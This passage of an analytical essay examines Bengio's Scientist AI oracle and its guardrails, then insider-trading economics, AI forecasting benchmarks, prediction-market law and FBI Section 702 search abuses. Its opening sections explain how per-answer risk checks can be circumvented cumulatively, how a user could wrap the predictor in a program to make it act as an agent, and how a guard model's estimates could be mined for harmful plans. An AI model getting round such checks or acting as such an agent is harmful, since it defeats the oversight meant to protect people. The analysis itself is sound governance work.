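As with the questions about the energy tax, answers that each pass the guardrail can still add up to harm, even if the operator is honest. Suppose α = 2 and each answer about the strike raises the log-odds of H by 1. The guardrail releases every answer, because it compares each new one with the risk that the earlier ones have already created. If the probability of H starts at 0.1%, it reaches 2% after three answers, 13% after five and 52% after seven.

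Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem. They define a second threshold, A<sub>safe</sub>, for the total increase in log-odds compared with a system that never answers, and state that checking each answer separately does not guarantee that the total stays below it. They suggest sharing a risk budget among the answers but leave the details to future work. With a budget of 3, the system would stop after the third answer about the strike, when the risk was 2%.

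The designer sets this limit too, and enforcing it requires a query log that covers everyone who might pool their answers. If the ministry, the police and the ruling party each had an account with its own limit of three answers, they could collect nine between them and raise the probability of harm to 89%.

### Users who exploit the predictor or turn it into an agent

Bengio and colleagues discuss misuse more directly in their 2025 paper. They warn that a user could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons, improve explosives or write propaganda for particular groups of voters. The user could also have it model how voters and the media would react to different ways of suppressing the opposition, then choose the most effective.

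A user could also turn the predictor into an agent, a system that acts in the world to achieve a goal. The predictor is meant to keep no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder for the system to pursue a plan of its own. But a user can supply the memory by writing a program that asks what an agent would do to achieve her goal, carries out the answer, and adds the result to the next question. In the ministry's case, the program might recommend an arrest, record how the strikers reacted, and ask what to do next. The predictor would still only answer questions, but together with the program it would be running a campaign against the strike. According to the paper, a user could build such a system without intending to.

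LawZero now wants to build agents from the predictor. Bengio told Wiblin that one can ask it how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose what to do. He believes he can extend the mathematical guarantees to these agents, but the 2026 paper does not cover such agents. Someone with access to the raw predictor could leave out the safety goal and ask only about their own.

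The 2025 paper's technical remedy is to use another copy of Scientist AI to judge whether a question or answer is too dangerous. The paper requires this guard to be at least as capable as the system it checks, since a weaker one might miss a danger. But a dishonest operator would control both copies and could use the guard's estimates to find the most harmful plan, much as the drug-discovery researchers used toxicity scores to find toxic molecules.

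Bengio and colleagues therefore stress that technical measures alone cannot deal with these risks, and call for legislation, regulation, legal incentives and international treaties. They don't expect developers to be careful enough voluntarily, because companies compete for profit and countries for military advantage, which gives each a reason to take risks that endanger everyone. Some people also want power for themselves. A company or country is unlikely to keep a guardrail that slows it down for long unless its rivals have to keep theirs too.

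### Why Bengio now worries more about people

In the same interview, Bengio told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a dictatorship that eventually spans the world was "probably even more likely" than humans losing control of AI. He thinks such a regime would be harder to remove than fascist or Soviet rule, because its leaders would have much better tools for watching people, shaping public opinion and finding their opponents.

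He didn't give a probability for either danger, but he said he ranked them this way because he could now see a way to avoid accidental loss of control. He had spent about eight months turning his intuitions about Scientist AI into mathematics and had become more optimistic about it. His ranking depends partly on his own design, so people who doubt that anyone will build it in time have less reason to accept the ranking. They might still fear dictatorship more, but they would need another argument.

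There are good reasons for doubt. The 2026 paper lists what the software that turns text into records must do but gives no finished method. Its accuracy claims describe what happens as data and computing power grow, and they rest on assumptions it supports only informally. A system may also be unable to learn what causes what from a fixed collection of records, without running its own experiments. In the 2025 plan, Scientist AI proposes experiments, people carry them out, and the results go into the next dataset. That might work, but it could be slower than letting an AI system run the experiments itself.

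Speed matters because LawZero has far fewer resources than the leading companies. By April 2026 it had raised about $35 million, while training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. It also plans to adapt existing models, which would be much cheaper but would give up the mathematical guarantees. When Wiblin asked whether the work might come too late, Bengio replied that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable, so it would be irrational not to try. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't make the work more likely to finish in time.

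Commenters on the interview raised problems that would remain even if LawZero succeeded. One commenter imagined a war in which one army's AI tells soldiers where to aim and the other army's AI fires the gun itself. The second army seems to have the advantage, so the first would be under pressure to turn its oracle into an agent.

Another reader imagined that Scientist AI was honest and slightly more capable than humans. A few careful people would ask whether their plan for building superintelligence was likely to end in disaster, and would drop it if so. Many others would simply ask how to build superintelligence. A third group would learn that their plan had an 88.5% chance of failing and go ahead anyway, to finish before the reckless people did.

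The 88.5% figure was invented, but the story is a serious challenge because it ends badly even with an honest, accurate predictor. A guardrail could withhold the instructions, but only from people who couldn't get a copy of the predictor without the guardrail. The reader thought Bengio would agree that the world needs to coordinate on AI safety to prevent this.

### Would a coalition hold too much power?

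Bengio's remedy is a coalition of countries, initially democratic ones, that would make decisions about advanced AI together. In the simplest treaty he described to Wiblin, members would promise to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate other countries economically, politically or militarily. He thinks people who want power can too easily capture a single company or government, while a diverse group can better withstand one bad member. Middle powers such as Canada, Britain, the EU and Australia could start the coalition, and might even overtake the leading companies by specialising in safety. He also wants more research on verification, so that rivals who distrust each other, such as the United States and China, could check each other's compliance with a treaty.

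Whether a coalition can withstand a bad member depends on how the members share control. Suppose there are five members, and each has a 10% chance over the next decade of electing a government that would misuse the oracle. If every member has its own copy, the chance that at least one elects such a government is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single country. If any three members must agree before anyone can use the oracle, misuse would require three or more such governments, and the chance of that is about 0.9%.

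These figures assume that the members' politics are independent. An economic crisis could bring similar governments to power in several members at once, so the real risk under joint control would be higher. The coalition is safer because of joint control, which would be difficult to maintain. No member could be allowed to keep a private copy of the AI, and members would need a way to check each other.

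Joint control also does little to protect countries outside the coalition, which have no vote on the questions. Before a trade negotiation, the members could ask the oracle for the worst terms that a poorer country would accept, and they might believe that driving a hard bargain is different from economic domination. The guardrail rule would protect the poorer country only if the members had included its losses in their definition of harm.

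Bengio would ideally include the whole world in the coalition, though he describes worldwide democracy as utopian. Each new member would leave fewer outsiders to exploit, but would make it harder to agree on a definition of harm and to check that everyone was following it. A small coalition could agree sooner, but if it had the best oracle, it would have the kind of power over other countries that Bengio wants to prevent. It would be less of a threat to them if its oracle was worse, but it would then have little influence over whoever had the best one.

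## Forecasts that only some traders can see

A trader who knows tomorrow's prices can profit with only money and people willing to trade, whereas a government that wants to break a strike needs police as well as an oracle's answer. Markets also make it possible to measure an informational advantage.

Suppose an asset trades at 50 today and will be worth either 100 or 0 tomorrow, with equal chances. One trader has an oracle that is right 90% of the time. If it predicts 100, the asset will be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 on average, so she buys at 50 and expects to gain 40 a unit. If it predicts 0, the asset will be worth only 10 on average, so she borrows a unit, sells it at 50 and buys it back later (a short sale), again expecting to gain 40. In both cases, the people who trade with her lose 40 a unit on average. These figures apply only until her own orders move the price.

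If everyone sees the oracle's answer before anyone trades, the price goes straight to 90 or 10. People who already own the asset become richer or poorer, but nobody can gain by trading on the answer. The oracle is equally accurate whether its answer is public or private, so the gain of 40 depends on who receives the answer and when. The gain would also disappear if other traders had already worked out that the asset had a 90% chance of being worth 100, because the price would already be 90.

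### Why private foreknowledge can add nothing to total wealth

The trader's gain exactly matches other people's losses. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that this is generally true of foreknowledge, his term for early knowledge of something that everyone will learn in time, such as next year's weather.

In his example, everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year, each person will have 200 units if the harvest is good, which has a 60% chance, or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims on next year's corn that pay out only after a good harvest, or only after a bad one. A good-harvest claim costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a bad-harvest claim costs 0.5, because corn would be scarcer after a bad harvest.

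Suppose one man learns that the harvest will be good. He sells his 80 bad-harvest claims, which he knows are worthless, for 40 units of present corn, and uses that corn to buy 133 more good-harvest claims. He will have 333 units next year instead of 200. The harvest is no bigger, so the extra corn comes from his neighbours. If everyone had learned the news at the same time, the prices of the claims would have changed and each person would still have had 200. Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay nothing for a public forecast in this market, although any one member would pay a lot to be the only person who had it.

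This result holds only if nobody can act on the forecast except by trading. Hirshleifer then lets each person give up one unit of present corn to grow 2.5 more units for next year, but they must prepare for either a good harvest or a bad one. At the original prices, a claim to 2.5 units after a bad harvest is worth 1.25 units of present corn, while the same claim after a good harvest is worth only 0.75, so everyone prepares for a bad harvest. A public forecast of a good harvest would make the good-harvest claim worth more, so everyone would prepare for a good harvest and have 202.5 units next year. A public forecast therefore has social value when it changes what people produce.

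Private foreknowledge does not have this effect, even on the person who has it. A trader who is the only one to know that the harvest will be good still prepares for a bad one, because prices haven't changed and uninformed traders will still buy the claims he knows will be worthless.

Once he has bought all the claims he can afford, he has a reason to spread the news, because he profits when the claims rise in price. An oracle's operator would have the same reason to trade first and publish afterwards. If farmers hear in time to change their plans, the public still gets some benefit.

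The operator may have an incentive to stay silent when people could prevent the predicted event. Suppose the oracle predicts that a mining company's dam will burst. An operator who has sold the company's shares short could publish the warning and profit from the fall in price, but she would probably make more if she stayed silent and the dam burst. Hirshleifer's model does not include this incentive because its forecasts are about weather, which nobody can prevent.

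He also describes practical limits on how much anyone can earn from foreknowledge. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, knew before anyone else that it would transform the cotton trade, and could have speculated in cotton or in land suitable for growing it. But speculators can bet only as much money as they can raise, and many other events could have moved the price of cotton. Selling the information is also difficult, because anyone can claim to know the future. A reliable oracle would weaken at least this last limit, because its operator could show buyers a long record of correct answers.

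### How much the advantage shrinks when others share it

The gain of 40 assumed a sole user whose trades did not move the price. In 1985, the economist Albert Kyle published a model of what happens when trades do move the price, and later researchers extended it to several traders with the same information.

In the one-round version, N traders know what an asset will be worth. Other people trade at the same time for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Dealers set the price after seeing only the total of all orders, so they can't tell which orders come from informed traders, and competition keeps the dealers' expected profit at zero. The asset's value and the uninformed orders vary independently, each following a bell curve, and everyone knows how widely they vary. Each informed trader chooses an order to maximize expected profit, without seeing the other informed traders' orders.

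Under these assumptions, Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give the informed traders' total expected profit as

σ<sub>v</sub>σ<sub>u</sub> × √N/(N + 1)

Here σ<sub>v</sub> is the standard deviation of the asset's value and σ<sub>u</sub> is that of the uninformed orders. The informed trader profits more when the value is harder to guess and when there is more uninformed trading to hide in.

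The fraction has a simple explanation. A sole informed trader limits her order, because buying more would raise the price she pays. On average she closes half the gap between the old price and the true value, and keeps the other half as profit on each unit. When N traders compete, each ignores the cost of her orders to the others. Together they trade √N times as much as she would and leave only 1/(N + 1) of the gap. Multiplying the two gives the total profit, and dividing by N gives each trader's share. If σ<sub>v</sub>σ<sub>u</sub> = 1, the results are:

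| Informed traders | Profit of each | Total profit | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 99% |

The informed traders' total profit equals the uninformed traders' total loss. If a regulator made an oracle's operator share its forecasts with one competitor, the operator's profit would fall by more than half, but the uninformed traders' losses would fall by only about 6%. Even with ten informed traders, the uninformed traders would lose more than half of what they would have lost to one. Sharing an oracle among a few large funds would therefore do much more to reduce the first fund's profit than to protect the public. An operator that sold its forecasts instead of trading on them would also have a reason to sell to only one buyer, because total profit is highest when there is one informed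 trader.

The result changes if the traders' forecasts contain different errors. Dridi and Germain's general formula implies that if each forecast has its own independent error, as variable as the asset's value, one trader would earn 0.35 but three would earn 0.41 in total. With four or more traders, each can earn more when all the forecasts are somewhat inaccurate than when all are perfect, because the traders compete less directly. A seller with several clients might therefore profit by giving each a slightly different and slightly less accurate answer.

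Traders can usually trade more than once. In Kyle's original model, a sole informed trader spreads her orders over time, and the price absorbs her information gradually. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that several traders with the same long-lived information compete so aggressively that the price absorbs most of it very quickly, and almost immediately if they can trade almost continuously. A sole user's advantage is therefore likely to last longer as well as earn more.

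These effects occur only if the traders compete, but two funds with the same forecast could agree to trade as one and would usually earn more in total. *Competition and collusion among strategic traders who face uncertainty* (Banerjee and Malikov, 2025) reports an exception when informed traders are very unsure how much uninformed trading there will be. A colluding pair then reduces its orders so sharply that two competing traders can each earn more than the pair's combined profit. A regulator therefore can't identify collusion from high profits alone.

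### How good AI forecasters are now

No present system is right 90% of the time about events priced at 50% by the market, but AI forecasting has improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a forum review, lists four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025 in which professional forecasters beat bots, although one of the gaps could have been due to chance. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

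On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a contest with hundreds of entrants and questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost. Forecasters earned the most points by staying closest to the right answer for longest. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the contest covered only four months, so it gives little evidence of how well AIs forecast over several years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

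ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of its questions are about figures in public datasets, and half come from prediction platforms, including markets where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the top system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41, so a gap at least this large would be unsurprising if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate.

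However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute adjusts for this with a statistical method that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving machines are being compared with a human score that stays fixed. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute acknowledges the problem and plans to collect new human forecasts this autumn.

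A trader has to beat the market price, so matching superforecasters isn't enough. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), compares 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices shown in the questions. In this analysis, 442 entries did significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested individually. But that price was ten days old when the forecasts were due, and a newer one was more accurate, so beating the old price doesn't prove that someone could have made money at the current one.

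There is little direct evidence of trading profit. According to Hindustan Times, the forecasting company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market. One of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a claim by the founder of another startup that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. It accepts the claim but notes that the result could be luck.

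Luck is also hard to rule out as an explanation for the $1.94 million. If all the bets had been fair, the chance of multiplying $35 by 55,000 would be at most one in 55,000, however the developer chose his stakes. But if 300,000 people gambled as boldly, about five could do it by chance, and journalists would hear about those five. A 6% gain over a few months could also be luck, or a reward for taking risks that did not materialise. To measure the advantage properly, an independent observer would have to record every trade by a group of forecasters chosen in advance, including those who lose money.

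The advantage is also hard to keep. Jeffrey Liang won the Metaculus Cup with a bot on which he says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars, beating four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. FutureSearch can produce a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, while one from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general chatbots are only about six months behind specialised forecasters. If so, many traders can get ordinary forecasts (N is large) and each should make little profit from them, though early access to a frontier model could give a few users a temporary lead.

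Six months is still a long time in a market. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts. He expects AI systems to dominate consumer prediction markets soon, leaving little profit for small investors without expensive tools. He sells such tools, so he has reason to overstate their value, but in Kyle's model, too, informed traders' profits come from uninformed traders.

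AI systems have so far been worse at conditional forecasts, meaning forecasts of what would happen if someone took a particular action, than at ordinary ones. The difference was significant when the Forecasting Research Institute tested the systems available about a year ago. A fund can profit from a forecast that a central bank will raise interest rates without knowing what would happen if the bank didn't, but a government choosing between policies needs conditional forecasts. AI forecasts may therefore become profitable for trading before they become reliable for public planning.

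### Whether the law reaches someone with a better model

US insider-trading law does not require all traders to have the same information. Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) explains that insider trading in the securities markets generally involves trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty to the company, its shareholders or the source of the information. Prediction-market contracts have no shareholders, so the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, must show that the trader breached a duty to the source.

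The CFTC has brought four such enforcement cases, according to the National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*. In one, a US soldier allegedly bet using classified information about the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's leader. The National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks* reports that he allegedly staked $33,034 and made about $409,881. In another, a Google engineer allegedly made about $1.2 million by looking up the year's most popular searches in an internal tool before Google published them.

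Someone who predicted the same operation from public flight records and satellite photographs would have breached no duty. The soldier also faces a charge under the "Eddie Murphy rule", which bars trading on information misappropriated from the federal government. The rule is nicknamed after the actor whose character in *Trading Places* profits from a stolen government crop report. But a trader who used a model to predict the crop report accurately from weather data would have stolen nothing, even if she made the same profit at the farmers' expense.

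Under Regulation FD, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000, a listed company that gives important non-public information to analysts, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, must also give that information to the public. It must do so at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, and promptly if it was accidental. The duty applies to the company and those who speak for it. An AI firm that predicts another company's profits from public data does not speak for that company, so the regulation allows it to sell the forecast to a single fund.

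A 2013 case in New York came closer to the problem of unequal access. Thomson Reuters, which had bought the right to distribute the University of Michigan's survey of consumer confidence, sold the results to some high-speed traders two seconds before its other subscribers received them. That was long enough for a computer to trade. The company agreed to suspend the practice after the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, opened an investigation. Thomson Reuters was entitled to sell the results, so the objection was to giving some traders a head start.

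A regulator could object in the same way if an oracle company promised its subscribers a forecast at noon and sent it to a favoured fund two seconds earlier. The comparison is weaker if the company sells the forecast only to that fund and promises nothing to anyone else. The 2013 agreement also didn't settle the law, because no court ruled on the practice.

Existing law covers some misuse of an oracle. If a company's lawyer asks about a secret merger and an employee of the oracle's operator reads the question in the query log and trades on it, the employee has probably breached a duty. The log helps detect misuse, but it also exposes valuable secrets to the people who can read it. An employee who trades on the operator's unpublished forecasts without permission might also be liable, and prosecutors allege similar conduct by the Google engineer. If the operator itself trades on those forecasts,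 however, it has not misappropriated anyone else's information.

The case of George Santos, a former congressman, illustrates that limit. He allegedly bet on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. The CFTC charged him with manipulation for allegedly making misleading statements about his plans, but not with insider trading, because the plans were his own information. He has since settled. An operator that asked its oracle "Will this contract pay out?" and traded on the answer would probably be safe, but one that asked "What could we announce to raise the price?" and then made a false announcement could face the same charge as Santos.

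Prediction markets can set stricter rules than the law does, and Legal 500 reports that some already do. They might ban operators from trading on unpublished forecasts, but would have trouble proving where a trader's estimate came from. There is also a good reason for the law to allow trading on better analysis. Analysts who study public data make prices more accurate, which helps people decide what to produce. A ban would penalise this useful research along with the exploitation of slower traders.

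Lawmakers could instead require the operators of unusually capable oracles to publish market forecasts before they or their clients trade on them. This would preserve the forecasts' public value and remove the private advantage, but someone else would have to pay for the forecasts. In Hirshleifer's corn market with production, publishing the news of a good harvest gives each person 2.5 more units next year, whereas a person who is the only one to know can gain 137.5. A village of more than 55 people would therefore gain more in total from publication than a single buyer would from keeping the news private. But that buyer would outbid any single villager, so the villagers would have to pay together, for instance through their government.

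## FBI searches of foreign-intelligence data about Americans

Insider-trading law restricts how people use information but hardly limits what they may ask. The best-documented attempt to control the questions themselves involves FBI searches of messages that US intelligence agencies collect from foreigners abroad. The system is a searchable database, not an AI, but like a reliable oracle it returns accurate answers, in this case messages that people really sent, whether or not the person asking has a good reason. Over the past decade, a court, Congress and government auditors have repeatedly examined who searches this database and why, and much of what they found is public.

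### What the FBI can search

Congress enacted Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. It lets the government gather foreign intelligence by making American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners outside the United States. For most other FISA surveillance, the government must show a judge probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Under Section 702, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court instead approves general procedures once a year, and the agencies choose the targets. The law lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues under the court's last approval.

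The agencies had about 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). They may not target Americans, but when a target exchanges emails with an American, the agencies collect that American's messages too. The FBI receives only the communications of targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. In 2025, these were about 10,600 targets, or 3.02% of the total. An agent can search these communications without a warrant for an American's name, phone number or email address, and read what that person wrote to the targets.

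To search legally, the agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, word the search so that it doesn't bring up much else, and have specific facts suggesting that the search will find it. The database cannot check any of this, so it returns the same messages whether the agent is investigating a spy or is curious about a neighbour.

### Searches that broke the rules

For several years, reviewers found few serious problems. In about 2016, lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, who check the FBI's searches, began to find many more improper ones, according to the department's inspector general in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). The lawyers attributed many of these to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the test. Agents could also run a batch job, which searches for many terms at once, so one badly chosen criterion could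 produce many improper searches. In 2018, the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practice was inconsistent with Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI personnel made more than 278,000 searches that did not meet the legal standard, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, journalists, members of Congress and crime victims. Common Dreams' *Congress Must End Warrantless Spying Program* (2026) quotes a list from the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for a warrant requirement. The list includes 141 of the protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. One employee ran 23,132 searches after the Capitol attack with no basis for expecting foreign intelligence,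 according to a court opinion reported by The Post Millennial. In the opinion, Judge Rudolph Contreras called the problems "persistent and widespread" and wrote that he might have to limit how many people at the FBI had access.

These numbers don't show how many agents acted in bad faith, and even the lawyers were unsure of the rules. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes an earlier inspector general's report in which the FBI's lawyers and the National Security Division often disagreed over basic definitions. But an agent who honestly misunderstands the rules gets the same access to a donor's emails as one who deliberately abuses them. The 278,000 searches are evidence that a rule can fail on a huge scale when it relies on each person to judge whether their own question is justified.

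### The reforms one by one

In 2019, the FBI changed its systems so that agents had to record a justification when they searched for an American. In 2020, Attorney General William Barr ordered it to set up an Office of Internal Auditing. The 278,000 improper searches all came after the FBI began requiring written reasons, so the requirement didn't prevent them. A written reason gives a reviewer something to check, but it can't stop an improper search if nobody reads it until the search is over.

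A change to the default setting seems to have done more. Until then, a search of the FBI's systems included Section 702 data unless the agent excluded it, so an agent looking up a witness could search intercepted messages without meaning to. In 2021 and 2022, the FBI introduced several reforms, including a requirement that agents opt in to that data. Searches about Americans fell from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to about 200,000 the next year, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. The other reforms probably contributed, but many of the earlier searches may have been accidental.

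The same package required advance approval for certain sensitive searches. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 in April 2024, extended this requirement to every search about an American. A supervisor or an FBI lawyer must now approve each search, and a lawyer must approve every batch job, however small. Political appointees may not take part in approving batch jobs or certain sensitive searches. Unlike an audit, prior approval can stop an improper search before anyone sees the messages, but the person who approves it also works for the FBI.

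In 2023, the FBI introduced penalties for improper searches. Employees who repeatedly make such searches through negligence face increasingly serious consequences, and the FBI refers reckless or intentional cases to its Inspection Division. The 2024 law made this policy a legal minimum and added consequences for supervisors.

That law also requires the Justice Department to audit every FBI search about an American within 180 days. The department's National Security Division and the FBI's own audit office have both been doing this. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General considered the work partly duplicative, but still wanted the division to keep checking every search because the audit office had too little expertise and had consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. The FBI was also able to downgrade its own auditor. In March 2025, it told the audit office's staff that the office would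 become part of the Inspection Division and lose its assistant director, who resigned the next month. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) describes this as closing the office, although an official fact sheet from March 2026 still lists the office as a reviewer.

The 2024 law banned searches made solely to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence. It also generally requires the FBI to notify congressional leaders when an agent searches for information about a member of Congress. But the law expanded surveillance too, by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and allowing the government to demand help from many more kinds of companies.

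The FBI's measured compliance with the search rules has improved. HSToday reports that an FBI audit after the reforms of 2021 and 2022 found that 96% of searches followed the rules, up 14 percentage points from the audit before the reforms. The official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), puts compliance at 98.9% for searches about Americans. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the widespread improper searches of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped, and that most remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. But it had only one year of data under the new law and declined to say that the problem was entirely in the past.

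### What the yearly counts leave out

The published totals look like a dramatic success:

| Year | FBI searches about Americans | Counting method |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | every search |
| 2022 | about 200,000 | every search |
| 2022 | 119,383 | each search term once |
| 2023 | 57,094 | each search term once |
| 2024 | 5,518 | each search term once |
| 2025 | 7,413 | each search term once |

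The years run from December to November. Under the current method, if agents search for the same email address 30 times in a year, the FBI counts it once. The two figures for 2022 suggest that counting this way lowers the total by about 40%, so the change in method explains only a small part of the fall since 2021. Under the same method, the total fell by 94% between 2022 and 2025. Batch jobs inflate the count, because if one term out of 50 relates to an American, the FBI counts all 50. The total rose by 34% in 2025, an increase that ODNI describes as slight.

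In August 2024, the National Security Division learned of a more serious gap. Agents had been using an "advanced filter function". According to Just Security, an agent looking at a foreign target's communications could open a list of the people in contact with the target, select an American and read that person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so agents probably recorded no reasons and obtained no approval, and the Justice Department did not audit what they did. The FBI disabled the function in early 2025. The division told the surveillance court that it had no access to historical data that would show whether the searches were lawful.

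Nobody knows how many of these searches there were. Goitein (2026), testifying to Congress for the Brennan Center in January, said the true total "may be much higher" than the official one. The official count omits these searches for all of 2024 but only for the first part of the 2025 reporting year, so some of the apparent increase in 2025 may come from agents returning to searches that the FBI counts. The omission also weakens the compliance figures, because the 98.9% rate covers only searches that the FBI identified as searches, and the filter tool let agents look up Americans without leaving a record in the log.

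A fall in the number of searches could mean fewer improper searches, fewer searches that might have uncovered a plot, or both, because the totals combine the two. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the department's Office of the Inspector General that they were very worried about agents missing threats by failing to run searches they should run. Some blamed "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline.

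### Whether a judge should approve each search

Critics want the FBI to get an independent judge's approval before it reads an American's messages. A Just Security article favouring a warrant requirement argues that this review is the core of the Fourth Amendment and that internal checks can't replace it. It cites a 2019 federal appeals court ruling that searching the data is separate from collecting it and needs its own constitutional justification. The trial court then found the searches in that case unconstitutional. The article also argues that warrants would make agents less timid, because the only consequence of bringing a weak case would be a refused application.

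Opponents reply that the government already holds the data lawfully. CSIS's *Section 702*, from a Washington think tank, compares a search to an FBI agent getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority, which needs no warrant. It adds that the surveillance court has ruled four times that a search is not a separate Fourth Amendment event. The comparison is not very close, because a taxpayer sends her return to the government, whereas an American who writes to a foreign target sends her message only to him, and no judge has considered whether there is reason to suspect her. But the courts disagree, so neither side can claim the law is settled.

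Another objection to requiring a warrant is practical. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Congress in January that requiring a separate warrant would be a mistake with something as important as terrorism or espionage (quoted in KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). The government's claim that more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 supports collecting the data, which a warrant rule would still allow. The objection is stronger for the 786 search terms that the FBI used in 2025 mainly to protect the person concerned, because a judge normally grants a warrant on suspicion, and the victim of a foreign hacker isn't suspected of anything. The proposed bills contain exceptions for security needs, so their effect would depend largely on how Congress worded those exceptions.

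The number of warrants might be manageable. Most proposals would let agents check, before applying for a warrant, whether an American had been in contact with a target. Just Security calculates from government statistics that this would eliminate 62% to 98% of the applications. With 7,413 searches, that leaves about 150 to 2,800 applications a year. The surveillance court issued between 278 and 352 individual orders a year from 2023 to 2025, so the new work could be anywhere from about half to ten times its present load. A warrant rule would not have solved the problem of the filter tool, because agents who didn't think they were making a search would not have applied for a warrant.

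### Renewal fails in 2026

In 2024, the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement by a vote of 212 to 212. Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Early on 17 April, more than a dozen Republicans blocked a five-year renewal with limited reforms, and about 20 joined most Democrats to defeat the 18-month renewal without changes that President Trump wanted (Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026)). House leaders did not allow a vote on a warrant requirement. Congress then extended the law by ten days.

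On 29 April, the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 for three years. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the bill would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches about Americans and ODNI to review every such search monthly. It also included criminal penalties, but no warrant requirement. Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, which the Senate would not accept. Congress passed a 45-day extension the next day, and on 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill.

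By then, Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to run ODNI temporarily, and Democratic support had collapsed. The rules on searches had not changed, but many Democrats who might have accepted them under another intelligence chief would not under Pulte. Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June.

Collection continued because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The approval runs through 17 March 2027, after which the government would generally need an individual order for each target. In November, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, though he feared companies might start refusing to cooperate.

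Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets in January, when their party takes control of both chambers. Representative Jim Himes, one of them, calls it the country's "most rigorously overseen" surveillance programme. More than two dozen civil-liberties groups have asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the annual defence bill, where members could not vote separately on warrants. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary published by a community news site on 4 December, reports that the question was still unsettled on 18 November.

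### If an AI answered the questions

In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, the civil-liberties groups also warn that AI tools make it cheaper and easier for the government to analyse Americans' data on a large scale, including data it buys from brokers.

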